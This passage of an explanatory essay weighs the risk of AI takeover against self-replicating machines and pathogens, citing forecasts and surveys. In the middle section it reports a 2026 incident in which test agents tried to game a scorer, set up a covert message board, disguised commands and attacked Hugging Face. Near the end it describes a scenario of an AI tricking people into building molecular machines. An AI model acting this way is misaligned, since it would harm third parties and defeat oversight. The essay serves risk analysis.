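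Later estimates mostly rated the risk from AI above that from engineered germs and included little about nanotechnology. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would. By existential catastrophe he meant extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

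A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The median estimates for extinction from engineered germs were 1 per cent among experts in that field and 0.01 per cent among superforecasters. The headline results had no separate figure for nanotechnology.

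A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question about how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent. The question had no deadline and didn't cover replicators, so the result doesn't show which danger is nearer.

Two more recent forecasts are narrower, and neither is about an AI takeover. Zhou and Freeman expected small self-copying AI models by the end of 2026, while the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought those were probably at least a decade away. If both are right, self-copying AI would come before any new free-range organism.

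Forecasters have also tended to expect molecular machines too soon, as Joy did with assemblers, and AI progress too late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in 2021 professional forecasters predicted the best model would score 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3 per cent. A few mistakes don't prove a rule, but they are a reason to be more sceptical of early dates for molecular machines than of early dates for AI.

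### What had happened by 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a test of hacking skills to tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the test, and many of the agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

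OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

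The agents were well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of that work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. They also developed shared signals for pausing or vetoing work. Brown and Duguid had expected machines to lack this kind of social organisation for a long time.

METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to help them read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had also disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

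During the break-in, the agents acted outside their instructions on a real company's network. It was not a takeover, because they were trying to pass a test and most of the activity died down within a few days as their runs ended. It was not an outbreak of replicators either, because OpenAI had launched the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

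By December 2026, nobody had reported a non-living physical machine that could copy itself from materials it found outdoors. This order of events counts against the claim that runaway physical machines are nearer than an AI takeover. It isn't conclusive, because breaking into a company is a very small part of taking control from humanity, just as joining DNA plates in a laboratory is a very small part of consuming a forest. But AI agents can already plan, cooperate and get past security, all skills a takeover would need, while no artificial machine can yet make all its own parts from raw materials, as a free-range replicator would have to do.

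Mindless replicators in general are a nearer danger than an AI takeover. Computer worms had been getting out of control for nearly 40 years by the time of the Hugging Face attack, and germs have been doing so for much longer.

### If AI designs the replicators

Capable AI might also make free-range machines possible. Joy overlooked the practical skill that experiments require when he claimed that knowledge would be enough, and AI could supply some of that skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that one motivated person with AI's help might be able to do what once took a team of experts, such as designing new pathogens.

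The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well people and AI models can solve practical problems in virus experiments. Expert virologists scored an average of 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while the best models scored about 45 per cent. A beginner given good answers might still fail to grow a virus in the lab. But a lack of practical know-how has probably stopped many people who could find the theory in a library.

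AI might shorten the path to molecular machines by less, because so much of the work is experimental. In the carbon experiment by Cowie and colleagues, for instance, the results usually contradicted their own calculation. Suppose a free-range machine would take 20 years to design and then 20 years of experiments. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall from 40 years to 22, with 20 of those still spent on experiments. To shorten it much further, AI would also have to speed up the experiments, perhaps by running thousands of microscopes at once.

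Eliezer Yudkowsky described a possible shortcut in 2008. A very capable AI might design proteins that assemble into simple molecular machines, order the DNA for them from commercial laboratories, and get someone to mix the ingredients by paying or tricking them. Those machines could then build better ones. The AI would have to predict how its proteins would behave with very little trial and error, and nobody knows whether that is possible. If it is, the machines might be mindless, but the catastrophe would still be an AI takeover.

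It is misleading to treat the two risks as independent, because very advanced AI could make a free-range machine more likely. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of very advanced AI by some date, and that the chance of a free-range machine by then is 20 per cent with such AI and 2 per cent without it. The overall chance of a free-range machine is then 11 per cent, and 10 of those 11 percentage points come from futures that also contain very advanced AI. Somebody with these estimates could be seriously worried about runaway machines and still expect AI to come first.

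Self-replicating machines could also make an AI takeover more dangerous. An AI that relied on people for chips and electricity would have a strong reason to keep them alive and working. If self-replicating machines could supply both, the AI would lose that reason, and people would lose one of their best ways of stopping it.

AI could also help defenders by designing better sensors or learning to tell a dangerous machine from a harmless microbe. Rees pointed out in 2017 that future risks can depend on which of two technologies arrives first. People would be much safer if sensors and clean-up machines were ready before cheap nanofactories spread. But an AI that could design a reliable sensor might also help somebody design a machine to evade it, so whether defenders got a head start would depend partly on who could use the AI first.
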